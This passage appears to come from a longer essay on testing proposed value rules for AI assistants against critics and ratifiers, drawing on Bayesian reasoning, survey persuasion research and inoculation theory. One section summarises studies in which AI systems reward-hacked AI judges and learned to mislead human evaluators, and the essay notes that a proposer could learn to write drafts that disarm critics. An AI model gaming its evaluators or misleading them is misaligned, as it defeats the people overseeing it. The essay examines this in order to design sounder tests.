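### From a result to a belief

How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on how often sound and unsound proposals would produce it. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let p be the probability that the proposal is sound before the test, s the probability that a sound proposal survives, and u the probability that an unsound one survives. Then

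P(sound | survived) = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × u]

P(sound | failed) = p × (1 − s) / [p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × (1 − u)]

The likelihood ratio of survival is s / u. If it is 1, survival is equally likely either way and should change nobody's belief.

In the table below, p is 0.60 and survival means that a majority still approves after hearing the critics. All the probabilities are invented. Real testers would estimate s and u from calibration proposals. They would not also subtract the drop in approval that critics cause for a sound proposal, because s already accounts for it.

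| Situation | Sound proposal survives (s) | Unsound proposal survives (u) | Likelihood ratio of survival | Belief after survival | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, honest critics | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.8 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Weak critics | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Misleading critics | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Draft that has inoculated its readers | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

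If 600 of 1,000 proposals are sound, capable and honest critics might pass 510 of the sound ones and 120 of the others. Of the 630 that pass, 81 per cent are then sound, compared with 24 per cent of those that fail (90 proposals). Either result is therefore informative, but neither settles whether a particular proposal is sound.

When the critics are weak, 910 of the 1,000 proposals survive. Because nearly all of them do, surviving raises the probability that a proposal is sound only from 0.60 to 0.63. Failures are rare but should still worry people, because even weak critics could find an objection strong enough to defeat the proposal.

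Misleading critics cause 60 per cent of sound proposals and 70 per cent of unsound ones to fail. A failure therefore lowers the probability that a proposal is sound only from 0.60 to 0.56, even though its share of the vote may have fallen sharply. Someone who looked only at the results for unsound proposals would mistake these critics for capable ones, because u is 0.30 in both rows. Telling the two kinds of critic apart requires sound calibration proposals.

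In the last row, the draft inoculates its readers by presenting weakened objections along with rebuttals. Sound proposals survive as often as they do against capable critics, but unsound ones survive twice as often, so the belief after survival falls from 0.81 to 0.68. A failure is also weaker evidence against a proposal than in the first row, because the critics catch fewer of the bad drafts. That depends on inoculation not protecting sound drafts. If it raised their survival rate to 0.95, the belief after failure would be 0.16. Ordinary calibration proposals wouldn't detect any of this, because the problem is in the draft's text, but a damaged copy of the draft might.

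Estimates from calibration proposals have their own errors. If three of ten flawed proposals survive, the best estimate of u is 0.30, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. The belief after survival in the first row could then be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95, and recruiting more ratifiers for the same ten proposals would hardly narrow that range. Planted flaws also make critics look better than they are. If the critics catch 70 per cent of planted flaws but only 44 per cent of natural ones, roughly the rate at which the database score caught its system's own errors, the true u is 0.56 and the belief after survival drops to 0.69.

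The final probability also depends on the starting probability, which may need to be lower than 0.60 if the proposer has searched through thousands of drafts for the best-liked one. If it starts at 0.30, surviving capable, honest critics raises it only to 0.55.

Whether 0.81 is high enough depends on how the harm of adopting an unsound proposal compares with the benefit of adopting a sound one. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, a proposal should go ahead only when its probability of being sound is above 0.75. Only the first of the four rows gives a surviving proposal a probability that high.

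### After a failure

If most of the ratifiers who withdrew name the same clause and the same fault, the drafters should revise the clause. If the fault is a hidden drawback, they may only need to add a sentence that plainly states it. Some ratifiers will then accept the drawback and others won't.

Giving ratifiers more time makes sense when their votes haven't settled. Approval may recover in the delayed vote even among those who read the reminder, or ratifiers' confidence may drop while their reasons vary widely. A longer discussion in which they can question both sides may then help more than a new draft.

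Rejecting a proposal is right when the objection is to its purpose, which rewording can't fix, or when repeated revisions fail for the same reason. But rejection leaves the current rules in place, which may never have been tested against critics. Testers can put the current rules through the same procedure. If the current rules lose more support than the draft does, rejecting the draft keeps the worse text in force.

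If the critics get sound calibration proposals rejected almost as often as unsound ones, rejection of the draft is only weak evidence that it is unsound. The testers should then find better critics, run the test again with new ratifiers, and report both results. They should decide whether to replace the critics from the calibration results alone, before they see the vote on the draft, so that nobody can dismiss critics just because the draft was rejected.

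### Revising against the same critics

It is useful to ask the same critics once whether a revision meets their objections. Repeating this trains the proposer to write drafts that pass, because it learns what these particular critics notice and which answers satisfy these ratifiers.

The cause is the same as in the search for the best-liked draft. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software agents that improved themselves by optimizing for an AI judge's score. They learned to do what the judge rewarded rather than the task itself, and favoured cases where the judge was wrong because points were easiest to gain there. Human evaluators can be exploited in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the reward was actual correctness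 instead, the answers improved but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. A revision that makes a value proposal sounder may similarly win no extra votes, and a proposer that keeps only the changes that win votes would discard it.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) comes closest to the case of a draft under revision. One copy of a language model wrote an essay and repeatedly revised it using scores and feedback from a second copy. Human raters scored the essays by the same criteria, and their scores diverged from the model's. The feedback was enough to cause this without retraining either copy.

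New critics help if they have different blind spots. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned to get higher scores from a small AI judge by writing overlong, needlessly repetitive replies, but this worked less well on a much stronger judge that wasn't used in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, models learned to produce misleading outputs that also scored highly on a popular benchmark with a different AI judge. Replacing one AI critic with a similar one may therefore not fix the problem.

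Repeated attempts also let unsound proposals pass by luck, even if the proposer learns nothing from earlier attempts. Suppose the drafters may try five times against the capable, honest critics in the table, each attempt is independent, and revisions don't affect soundness. An unsound proposal has a 0.30 chance of surviving each attempt, but a 0.83 chance of surviving at least one of the five. A sound proposal is almost certain to survive at least one. If the testers learn only that the proposal eventually passed, their confidence that it is sound should rise from 0.60 to 0.64, not to 0.81.

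Statisticians know this problem from data analysis. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) gives the example of a researcher who tests enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne to eventually find one that appears to have it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The Reusable Holdout*, explain that standard methods assume the analyst chose the procedure before seeing the data, but real analysts choose each step based on the last. A common precaution is to reserve some data until the end. Dwork and colleagues devised a way to consult the reserved data many times by revealing very little about them each time.

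Testers can reserve critics and ratifiers in the same way. One panel works with the drafters for as many rounds as they like. A second panel, whose members have never seen the proposal and differ from the first panel in background and method, attacks the final text once in front of new ratifiers. The testers publish the number of attempts along with the result. If the proposal fails, the public will want to know why, but the proposer can prepare for any objection the testers disclose. The testers can therefore publish the reasons in full only if they have a third panel ready for the next draft.

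## How often counterarguments change people's moral and political judgements

The critique test would be useless if people never changed their answers when challenged, or if nearly everyone did, whatever the subject. For decades, survey researchers have asked people for their opinions, presented counterarguments and then asked again. Most of this work concerns politics, but it gives testers some idea of how many reversals to expect.

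### The counter-argument technique

Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock (1991), in *Ideology and issue persuasibility*, describe a problem much like telling endorsement from approval. Many Americans said they favoured racial equality, but the researchers doubted that all of them were committed to it. They proposed that people mean what they say if they stick to it under pressure to take it back. An interviewer would therefore let people declare their support for government help for black Americans, then try to talk them out of it.

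Sniderman and Thomas Piazza used the technique in *The Scar of Race* (1993), challenging white Americans on whichever side of an issue they took. Sniderman reports in *The New Politics of Race* that 44 per cent abandoned their position on government spending for black Americans and 42 per cent on fair treatment in employment, but only 24 per cent did so on fair housing laws and 20 per cent on affirmative action in colleges. He concludes that many people's views on race were open to argument in both directions, whereas by the original standard of sincerity, the people who changed their position had not meant what they said.

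Commercial pollsters ask similar questions. Marshall (2018), in *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments*, searched a large archive of American polls and found 287 counterarguments from 1973 to March 2018, more than half of them about health care. On average, 38 per cent of respondents gave up their first answer, but the figure ranged from 2 to 86 per cent depending on the argument. One poll asked whether all private health plans should have to cover maternity care. Of the supporters, 28 per cent switched after hearing that some people would pay for benefits they did not use, and 43 per cent of opponents switched after hearing that maternity cover would otherwise become unaffordable for some people who needed it.

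These figures overstate how many people switched to the opposite view, because Marshall also counts those who moved to "don't know" or refused to answer. Many of the questions also began with words like "What if you heard that", which encourage respondents to assume the claim is true. Someone who says she would oppose a policy if it raised prices may not believe that it would.

Marshall also looked for conditions that make switching more common. In his simpler statistical model, people who initially favoured a policy switched about 5 percentage points more often than those who opposed it. Each counterargument a person had already heard added about 4 points, and answering online added about 9. Switching was less common on familiar subjects such as war and pensions. The predicted switching rate is 60 per cent for people who favoured a policy on an unfamiliar subject, were asked late in an online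 survey and had already heard three counterarguments. It is 21 per cent for people who opposed a military action, were asked early in a survey that was not online and had heard no counterarguments.

A critique test would resemble the first case, because most of the ratifiers whose votes matter start out in favour, the subject is unfamiliar, and they may hear several objections online. A reversal rate of 40 or 50 per cent might therefore be ordinary for such a test, which is another reason to compare it with the rate for sound calibration proposals. However, these conditions explain only about a fifth of the variation in Marshall's data, so the quality of the arguments could still matter a good deal.

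### Tolerance and intolerance in Russia

The political scientist James Gibson used the technique in a 1996 survey in Russia, published as *A Sober Second Thought* (1998). He treated each person's first answer as an "opening bid" and tested how firmly they held it. The procedure and approximate figures below come from Wikisum's *Gibson*, a set of graduate students' notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy.

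Respondents first named political groups they disliked. They then imagined that the authorities in Moscow had kept one of these groups off the ballot in a parliamentary election, and said whether they supported the decision. Those who opposed the ban heard three common arguments for it, those who supported it heard three against it, and both could change their answer after each argument. About 67 per cent of the sample supported the ban at first, and about 50 per cent still did after hearing the arguments against it. About 23 per cent opposed it at first, and about 13 per cent still did after hearing the arguments for it. So roughly a quarter of the ban's supporters changed their answer, compared with more than two-fifths of its opponents.

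Gibson concluded that it was easier to argue people out of tolerance than out of intolerance. People who felt threatened by a group were harder to argue out of intolerance and easier to argue out of tolerance. Even strongly tolerant people were easier to persuade, partly because they held other democratic values that could override tolerance. Marshall notes that researchers have found the same asymmetry outside Russia. A likely reason is that a tolerant person is putting up with something she dislikes, so she already has a motive to change her mind, while an intolerant person's dislike supports the view she already holds.

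Some clauses in a value proposal require this kind of restraint, such as one requiring an AI assistant to help people argue for lawful views that most ratifiers detest. Critics could probably talk ratifiers out of approving that clause more easily than a clause banning the same views, even if both were equally sound. Testers would need sound calibration proposals that also require restraint. Otherwise, they may mistake how easily people are argued out of tolerance for a defect in the text.

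The overall vote in Gibson's experiment moved toward tolerance, even though people who gave tolerant answers were more likely to give way, because many more people started out intolerant. If everyone who gave way crossed to the other side, 17 per cent of the sample became tolerant and 10 per cent became intolerant, which would have raised the tolerant share from 23 per cent to 30.

### Oregon's citizen panels

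A pollster's counterargument is usually a single sentence. Since 2010, Oregon voters have had access to more considered arguments through the Citizens' Initiative Review, which the state legislature authorised. Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* that about two dozen voters, chosen to be representative, spend five days studying a single ballot measure. They question advocates on both sides and write a statement for the official voters' pamphlet. In 2010 the statement listed the findings that at least 14 panellists considered relevant and accurate, followed by separate arguments from panellists for and against the measure.

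One of the measures that year, Measure 73, raised the minimum sentence for repeat offenders convicted of certain serious sex crimes from 100 months to 300. It also required at least 90 days in jail for a third drunk-driving charge. The ballot title mentioned both penalties but not the cost, which officials expected to reach $18 million to $29 million a year after five years. In an online experiment, reading the panel's statement changed what voters knew about the measure, how they traded off competing values and how they intended to vote.

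*Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature on the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (Gastil and Knobloch, 2021) also describes two statewide surveys. One questioned voters online in August and again in the last two weeks of the campaign, and the other telephoned at least 200 new people in each of the last nine weeks. On balance, people who read the statements knew more about Measure 73 and the other measure reviewed that year, on medical marijuana, and were "much less inclined to support either one". Voters who choose to read a statement may differ from those who don't, so the experiment is better evidence that reading it caused the change.

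Support fell even though readers saw the case for each measure beside the case against it. They were therefore in a similar position to the critique test's reply group, whose members read the proposer's answer along with the critique. Perhaps some voters had supported the measures because of their titles and stopped when they learned the details. This is more plausible than mere pressure to change sides because readers gained knowledge, and not only in 2010. *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* (2016) reports an online experiment on the 2012 review in which reading the statements substantially increased voters' knowledge.

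Most Oregon voters never read the 2010 statements, and Measure 73 passed with 56.9 per cent of the vote. The marijuana measure failed with 44.2 per cent. Similarly, a critique test that turns ratifiers against a proposal shows how people vote after reading the criticism. The public may vote very differently if few people read it.

### ChatGPT against trolley judgements

Voters have a lot to learn about the costs and consequences of ballot measures, but the moral dilemmas in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) require almost no factual knowledge. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, saving the five means pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

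The researchers, at Kobe University in Japan, recruited 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83. Participants took a standard intelligence test on the first day. On the second, they rated the sacrifice in each dilemma from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), then rated their confidence in the judgement and its difficulty on five-point scales. They then read aloud a ChatGPT argument for the opposite view and rated the sacrifice again. The researchers counted a change as a reversal if it crossed the midpoint of the scale.

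The researchers had used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to prepare four arguments, one against each possible answer to each dilemma. Each argument drew on five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals. Participants watched a recording of the text appearing in ChatGPT and could not reply, so everyone who gave the same answer to a dilemma saw the same argument.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the sacrifice appropriate at first | 64.61% | 26.92% |
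| Reversed their judgement, all participants | 32.31% | 36.92% |
| Reversed their judgement, younger adults | 23.21% | 32.14% |
| Reversed their judgement, older adults | 39.19% | 40.54% |

The difference in reversals between the dilemmas was not significant, though Tamura and colleagues had expected fewer in the footbridge dilemma because most people feel a strong aversion to pushing the man. The overall difference between the age groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.08), but older adults moved significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma.

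The researchers also estimated how each factor was related to reversal while holding the others constant. In the switch dilemma, each extra point of confidence went with 43 per cent lower odds of reversing, and each extra point of difficulty with 44 per cent higher odds. Older adults' odds were 4.6 times those of younger adults, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 15.5. In the footbridge dilemma, the link with difficulty was about as strong, but the link with confidence was weaker and not quite significant. Each extra IQ point in that dilemma went with about 6 per cent lower odds, or roughly 45 per cent lower for ten points. Neither general trust in AI nor previous use of chatbots predicted reversal in either dilemma.

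If value proposals work the same way, a proposal on a hard question will lose more approval than one on an easy question, whatever its merits. Testers should therefore choose calibration proposals that match the draft in both initial approval and ratifiers' initial confidence. They should also be careful about attributing reversals to age. In this sample, 84 per cent of the younger adults and 12 per cent of the older ones had used a chatbot before, so unfamiliarity with chatbots could explain part of the difference between the age groups.

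The study was small and the researchers did not preregister it, so they describe their tests as exploratory. They point out that no group read arguments written by humans, so they cannot say whether it mattered that the arguments came from an AI. The study also had no group that judged the dilemmas twice without reading a counterargument. Some people who first chose 3 might have chosen 4 the second time anyway, and the researchers would have counted them as reversals.

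The setting may also have encouraged people to give way. An experimenter reminded each participant of their first answer before presenting the argument against it. Participants learned only at the end that the dilemmas had no correct answer and that the AI had not found their judgement to be wrong, so some may have believed until then that it had.

### What a reversal says about the view

ChatGPT argued against whichever answer a participant gave. If people abandon both answers at similar rates, their reversals can't tell us which answer is better. Let p be the share of people who approve at first, a the share of approvers who withdraw, and b the share of rejecters who come round. The share who approve afterwards is

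p′ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a and b are both equal to r, this simplifies to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

When r is below one half, every majority shrinks towards an even split. If both sides reversed equally often at the Kobe study's overall rates, approval of the sacrifice would fall from 65 to 55 per cent in the switch dilemma and rise from 27 to 44 per cent in the footbridge dilemma. Most of the difference between the two dilemmas would disappear, even if nobody had found a reason to think them more alike.

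The difference between a and b is more informative. A critique test measures only a, because all its critics argue against the proposal. Testers could estimate b by giving the ratifiers who first voted no an equally well-argued case for the proposal. If 30 per cent of approvers withdraw their approval and 5 per cent of rejecters switch to approval, the objections may be stronger than the defence. If 30 per cent of both groups change sides, many ratifiers probably had no settled view. The comparison can mislead, though. In Gibson's experiment, tolerant answers were easier to change than intolerant ones for reasons unrelated to which were right.

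People often have no settled view. Gibson and Gouws's *Overcoming Intolerance in South Africa* questions the traditional assumption in survey research that people who say they favour something are reporting an attitude they already have. It asks whether people in a rapidly changing society have a broad or stable enough store of information to do that. Few ratifiers will have thought much about whether an AI assistant should keep a user's confidences, so many will form a view while answering. Their second vote may reflect another attempt to form a view more than a change of mind.

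Reversal rates can also make arguments look more powerful than they are. In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) ran 20 survey experiments on political persuasion and found that people moved towards the information they received, whatever their initial beliefs, but only slightly. A slight move is enough to reverse the judgement of anyone who starts near the middle. If half of the approvers on a six-point scale chose 4, the lowest approving score, an argument that moved everyone down by one point would reverse that half. Ratifiers' confidence ratings help testers distinguish many small shifts from a few complete changes of mind.

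Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no evidence that arguing with people hardens their opinions, a result some researchers have worried about. They ran three large survey experiments under conditions that should have favoured this effect. If approval of a proposal rises after criticism, testers should therefore suspect chance or weak critics before concluding that the criticism backfired.

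### Loyalty to an earlier answer

Other experiments suggest that reasons seldom change moral decisions. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Stanley and colleagues asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma. Participants then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other one, or both, and decided again. Opposing reasons changed more decisions than supporting reasons did, but the effects were consistently small, and most people kept their first decision whatever they read. Participants also rated reasons for their own choice more highly.

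About two-thirds of the Kobe participants also kept their judgement, so the two sets of results are closer than they look. Stanley and colleagues add a comparison with people who read only reasons for their own choice. These people had no new cause to abandon it, so their changes show how unsteady the answers were to begin with. Reading opposing reasons led to little more change than that.

People also defend moral views they never expressed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate moral statements on a paper survey. They then used a trick with the paper to replace two of the statements with their opposites, so someone who had agreed that a practice should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed. When the researchers asked for explanations, 69 per cent of the participants missed at least one of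 the two reversals, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

These two seemingly conflicting findings could both be explained if people defend an answer partly because they believe they gave it, and not only because they agree with its content. That would be why people who resist good reasons to change their minds can still fail to notice when someone else changes their answers. A ratifier who still approves after hearing the critics may also be defending an earlier answer, which is another reason to include a group that votes only once.

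Choice blindness also weakens the evidence from ratifiers' reasons. A fluent explanation shows that a person can argue for the clause, but the Swedish participants could also argue for views they had just rejected. Reasons written before the critics speak are somewhat better evidence than reasons given afterwards, and answers about a new case are better still. If a ratifier says she approves of secrecy because it protects frightened people, testers can ask how the clause should apply to a frightened person nobody has mentioned, since someone who holds the principle should be able to apply it.

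### Declining to be persuaded

A ratifier might have no answer to an objection and keep her vote anyway. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended this kind of response in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and finding him convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing, and then Velikovsky's replies to them. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in this field and that finding an argument convincing was therefore no evidence that it was true, so he chose to trust the archaeologists.

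This is Bayes' rule applied to one's own judgement. Before hearing an objection, a ratifier might think there is a 20 per cent chance that it will identify a serious flaw. On a subject she understands, she might be unable to answer 90 per cent of the objections that identify real flaws and 30 per cent of the spurious ones. If she can't answer an objection, the chance that it has identified a serious flaw rises to 43 per cent. On a subject she doesn't understand, she might be unable to answer 75 per cent of spurious objections instead of 30. The chance then rises only to 23 per cent, so she learns almost nothing from losing the argument.

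The policy protects ratifiers from a clever critic with a bad case and from a clever proposer, but the test would stop working if everyone followed it. Suppose that, among ratifiers who engage with the arguments, critics lower approval of a sound proposal by 10 points and of a flawed one by 40. If 60 per cent of ratifiers disregard every argument, those losses shrink to 4 points and 16. A flawed proposal that started at 80 per cent approval would then drop to 64 and pass, instead of dropping to 40 and failing.

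Alexander still trusted his own reasoning on most questions, and withheld that trust mainly in fields he knew little about and where deceptive arguments were common. Critics can use the same distinction by raising objections that a ratifier can check. She has good reason to discount a forecast that a clause will weaken democratic institutions over twenty years, since she can't check it and an equally fluent critic could predict the reverse. She has much less reason to discount an objection that describes a case in which an assistant could not obey two clauses at once, because she can read the clauses and check for the conflict herself, however persuasive the critic is.

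## How a draft can prepare people to dismiss its critics

If a draft has already answered a similar-sounding objection, a ratifier may dismiss a new one that she could easily check. Psychologists have studied this effect since 1961, when William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis suggested that weak arguments against a belief can protect it from stronger ones later, much as a weakened virus protects the body from disease. This idea became known as inoculation theory.

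### The first experiments

McGuire and Papageorgis worked with cultural truisms, which are beliefs that nearly everyone in a society holds and nobody questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth often. McGuire assumed that people protect such beliefs by avoiding arguments against them. They feel confident but have no practice in defending the beliefs, so a strong attack catches them unprepared. McGuire therefore wanted to show people counterarguments weak enough to stimulate their defences without overcoming them.

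The treatment has two parts. In the first, called threat, the person realises that someone could attack her belief and becomes motivated to defend it. In the second, she reads a weak counterargument with a refutation that gives her an answer and shows her how to argue back.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes the 1961 experiment, which compared inoculation with no treatment and with a "supportive" defence, consisting only of arguments for the belief. A few days later, participants read strong arguments against the belief, and the inoculated ones changed their minds least. The original publication gave too few statistics to tell how large the effect was, so Fransen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities.

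The students read essays on two truisms, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that it is important to invest in education. They then rated their belief in each from 1 to 15. Two to seven days later, they read an attack on both truisms and rated their beliefs again. Average belief fell by 2.40 points after the supportive essays, 2.22 after no essays and 1.40 after the inoculating essays.

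Inoculation therefore prevented more than a third of the fall in belief, while praise for the belief prevented none of it. The benefit looks smaller in the final ratings because the inoculated students started slightly lower. After the attack, they were only 0.60 points above the untreated group. The effect also varied by topic. On education, belief fell by 1.74 points with inoculation and 3.04 without. On antibiotics, the falls were 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

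Events in the critique test follow the same order, so a draft that previews objections is in the position of the inoculating essay.

### Objections the draft never mentioned

Real critics will probably raise some objections that the draft previews and some that it doesn't. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs Against Persuasion*, tested both kinds on 168 students at the University of Illinois. The students read messages of about 600 words on four health truisms, with the attack immediately after the defence. The attack used strong versions of either the counterarguments that the defence had refuted or two new ones. The table shows average belief after the attack, again on a scale from 1 to 15. Belief averaged 12.44 with neither a defence nor an attack.

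| Defence before the attack | Attack repeats the refuted arguments | Attack uses new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Arguments for the belief | not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refuted counterarguments | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Students who read only refutations of counterarguments were almost completely protected against those counterarguments, but not at all against new ones. Students who also read arguments for the belief resisted both. McGuire proposed that the refuted counterarguments made students realise the belief needed defending, and the supportive arguments gave them something to defend it with. A draft that praises its own clauses and previews a few objections contains both kinds of material.

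McGuire also had to explain why refutation alone had protected against new arguments in two earlier studies, where the attack came two days or a week later. Papageorgis and McGuire had designed one of those studies specifically to test for that effect. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their own support for a belief they have never had to defend, so protection against new arguments should first grow and then fade.

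Banas and Rains's (2010) meta-analysis of inoculation studies did not find this pattern. Resistance was about the same whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, and it decayed after two weeks. Protection was also about as strong against new arguments as against refuted ones. Treatments that made people feel more threatened did not produce significantly more resistance, which casts some doubt on the first part of the theory.

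Fransen and colleagues give the average effects from this meta-analysis as f = 0.21 against no treatment and f = 0.11 against a supportive defence. For two groups of equal size, the difference between averages is 2f, or about 0.4 and 0.2 standard deviations here. These effects are modest but could decide a vote if many ratifiers are close to changing their minds. A more recent review of inoculation against misinformation, Hammel (2025), in *Pre-Bunking and Debunking*, also finds that resistance almost always decays about two weeks after treatment.

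Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) found that two-sided presentations left people more resistant to later "counterpropaganda" for the opposite view than one-sided presentations did. McGuire's results help explain why. The refutations in a two-sided message protect against the arguments they answer. The supportive arguments add no protection against those same arguments, but they help considerably against new ones.

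These defences can work even if they are not true. McGuire's messages contained what he called purportedly factual information, and he told the students afterwards that he had prepared them as propaganda, without necessarily respecting the evidence. One of the truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to detect tuberculosis, so any student who resisted the attack on it was holding on to advice that doctors no longer give.

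Many clauses in a value proposal are controversial, unlike the truisms McGuire studied. Almost everyone would accept that an assistant should respect human dignity, but people already know that others disagree about what it should say on abortion. McGuire warned that his results might not carry over to controversial beliefs. He predicted that supportive arguments would protect such beliefs better than they had protected truisms, because people who expect an attack are already motivated to look for support. A persuasive preamble to a disputed clause might therefore make people's approval more resistant to criticism, even if it mentions no objections.

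The first vote will not show whether a draft has inoculated its readers against later criticism. In McGuire's experiment, supportive arguments alone raised belief to 13.48 before any attack but gave little protection, while refutation alone did not raise belief. A proposer that selects drafts by their first vote will therefore tend to choose ones that contain only supportive arguments. If it can run the whole critique test on simulated ratifiers beforehand, it will tend to choose drafts that raise and refute objections in advance.

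### How a weakened objection works

Suppose a draft contains the clause "The assistant follows a parent's instructions about which subjects it may discuss with their child." The strongest objection is that the clause would do the most harm in families where children most need help, because a parent who is hurting a child could forbid the assistant to discuss abuse. If a nine-year-old asked whether other fathers hit their daughters, the assistant would have to change the subject, and she might have nobody else to ask.

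The draft's preamble mentions a different problem: "Some people worry that teenagers will resent rules about what they can discuss. Teenagers have always resented rules, and parents who love their children are in the best position to set them."

A critic later describes the nine-year-old to a ratifier, who replies, "The draft dealt with that. Children always want more freedom, but their parents know them best."

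The ratifier recognises the subject, parents restricting children, and repeats the answer she has read. But that answer assumes a loving parent, and the objection is about a violent one. Because the draft has a sulky teenager in place of the frightened girl, the ratifier feels she has already considered the objection when she has only considered an easier one. If the preamble had not raised the subject, she might have had to think about the girl.

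The ratifier keeps her vote, is confident, and can give a reason. Testers who only check whether she has a reason will count this as a success. They need to compare the reason with the objection, or try her on a new case. Suppose a boy asks the assistant whom he can call because his mother has locked him out of the house, and she has forbidden the assistant to discuss family matters. If what the clause requires here surprises the ratifier, the preamble did not prepare her to judge the objection.

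### Fair disclosure

An honest drafter also has to mention objections, so testers can't treat every rebuttal in a draft as manipulation. A fair drafter states an objection as strongly as its supporters would. For this clause, the drafter could write: "A parent who is hurting a child could use this rule to stop the assistant from telling the child where to find help. We left out an exception for suspected abuse. It would protect some children, but the assistant would often be wrong and would turn children against parents who had done nothing wrong."

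Some ratifiers will vote no as soon as they read this. A ratifier who voted yes can respond to the critic's description of the girl by saying, "I know, and it worries me, but I think false suspicions would damage many more families." This ratifier may be mistaken about how often the assistant would be wrong, but she is answering the critic's objection.

Both versions might lose few votes when the critics speak. With fair disclosure, the ratifiers who can't accept the drawback have already voted no. Many readers of the weakened version would reject the drawback if they recognized it, but they still don't. Testers therefore can't tell the two drafts apart by a small fall in approval. The share who approve at the end is more useful, but the testers also need to examine the text.

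Testers can do this by showing the critic the draft's statement of her objection and asking whether she would be happy for ratifiers to read it instead of her own. In the example, she would refuse the sentence about teenagers and might accept the one about a parent who is hurting a child. An objector can always say that someone has understated her case, so the testers should ask several critics, including some who support the clause. If even supporters think the draft states an easier objection than hers, pride is unlikely to explain her complaint.

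### Growing more confident after a weak attack

Critics can inoculate ratifiers too. If a critic makes a poor objection and the ratifier answers it herself, she has refuted a weakened argument, much as she would when reading a draft written to inoculate her. She may also become more certain of her original view.

Tormala and Petty (2002), in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, report several experiments on people who resisted persuasion. Participants became more certain of their attitudes only if they noticed that they had resisted and believed the attack was strong. If they believed it was weak, their certainty did not change. The added certainty later affected how well they resisted further attacks and how closely their intentions matched their attitudes.

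The attacker's identity has a similar effect. In both experiments in *Source Credibility and Attitude Certainty*, people who argued against a message became more certain of their own view only when the message came from a source with high expertise. A critique test that introduces its critics as leading ethicists, or as the most capable AI system available, but gives them poor arguments could therefore make ratifiers more confident in the draft.

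Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because surviving a good attack is evidence that a proposal is sound. Suppose a ratifier thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a clause has no serious flaw. Strong critics would expose a serious flaw 70 per cent of the time, weak critics would do so 15 per cent of the time, and neither would persuade her that a sound clause was flawed. If strong critics find nothing, her confidence should rise to

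0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.83

If weak critics find nothing, it should rise only to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.85) = 0.64

A ratifier who hears weak critics but believes they are strong will therefore be 83 per cent confident when the evidence supports only 64 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why how the critics are introduced matters as well as what they argue.

Careful ratifiers may be the most exposed to this mistake. Two studies in *Resistance to Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* found that certainty increased mainly when people thought hard about the message. One study asked participants how much they had thought about the message, and the other measured how much they generally enjoy thinking. So a long, serious session with poor critics does not protect ratifiers from misplaced confidence, and may make it more likely.

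Greater certainty usually makes an attitude harder to change, though perhaps not for everyone. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has rather than always strengthening it. If so, a ratifier with mixed feelings about a clause may not become harder to persuade as she becomes more certain of her attitude.

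Testers should introduce critics in neutral terms and avoid telling ratifiers that the draft has "survived" an attack. They also have reason to use new ratifiers when a better panel of critics replaces a weak one, because resisting the first panel may have given the original ratifiers misplaced certainty, which would make the second panel look weak too.

### What testers can do about an inoculating draft

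The simplest precaution is to let the critics read the draft before they write, so they can see which objections it weakened and present them properly. But restating an objection at full strength may not be enough. McGuire's attack did this in the condition where refutation worked best, and belief stayed at 12.16, close to the 12.44 of students who had never met an attack.

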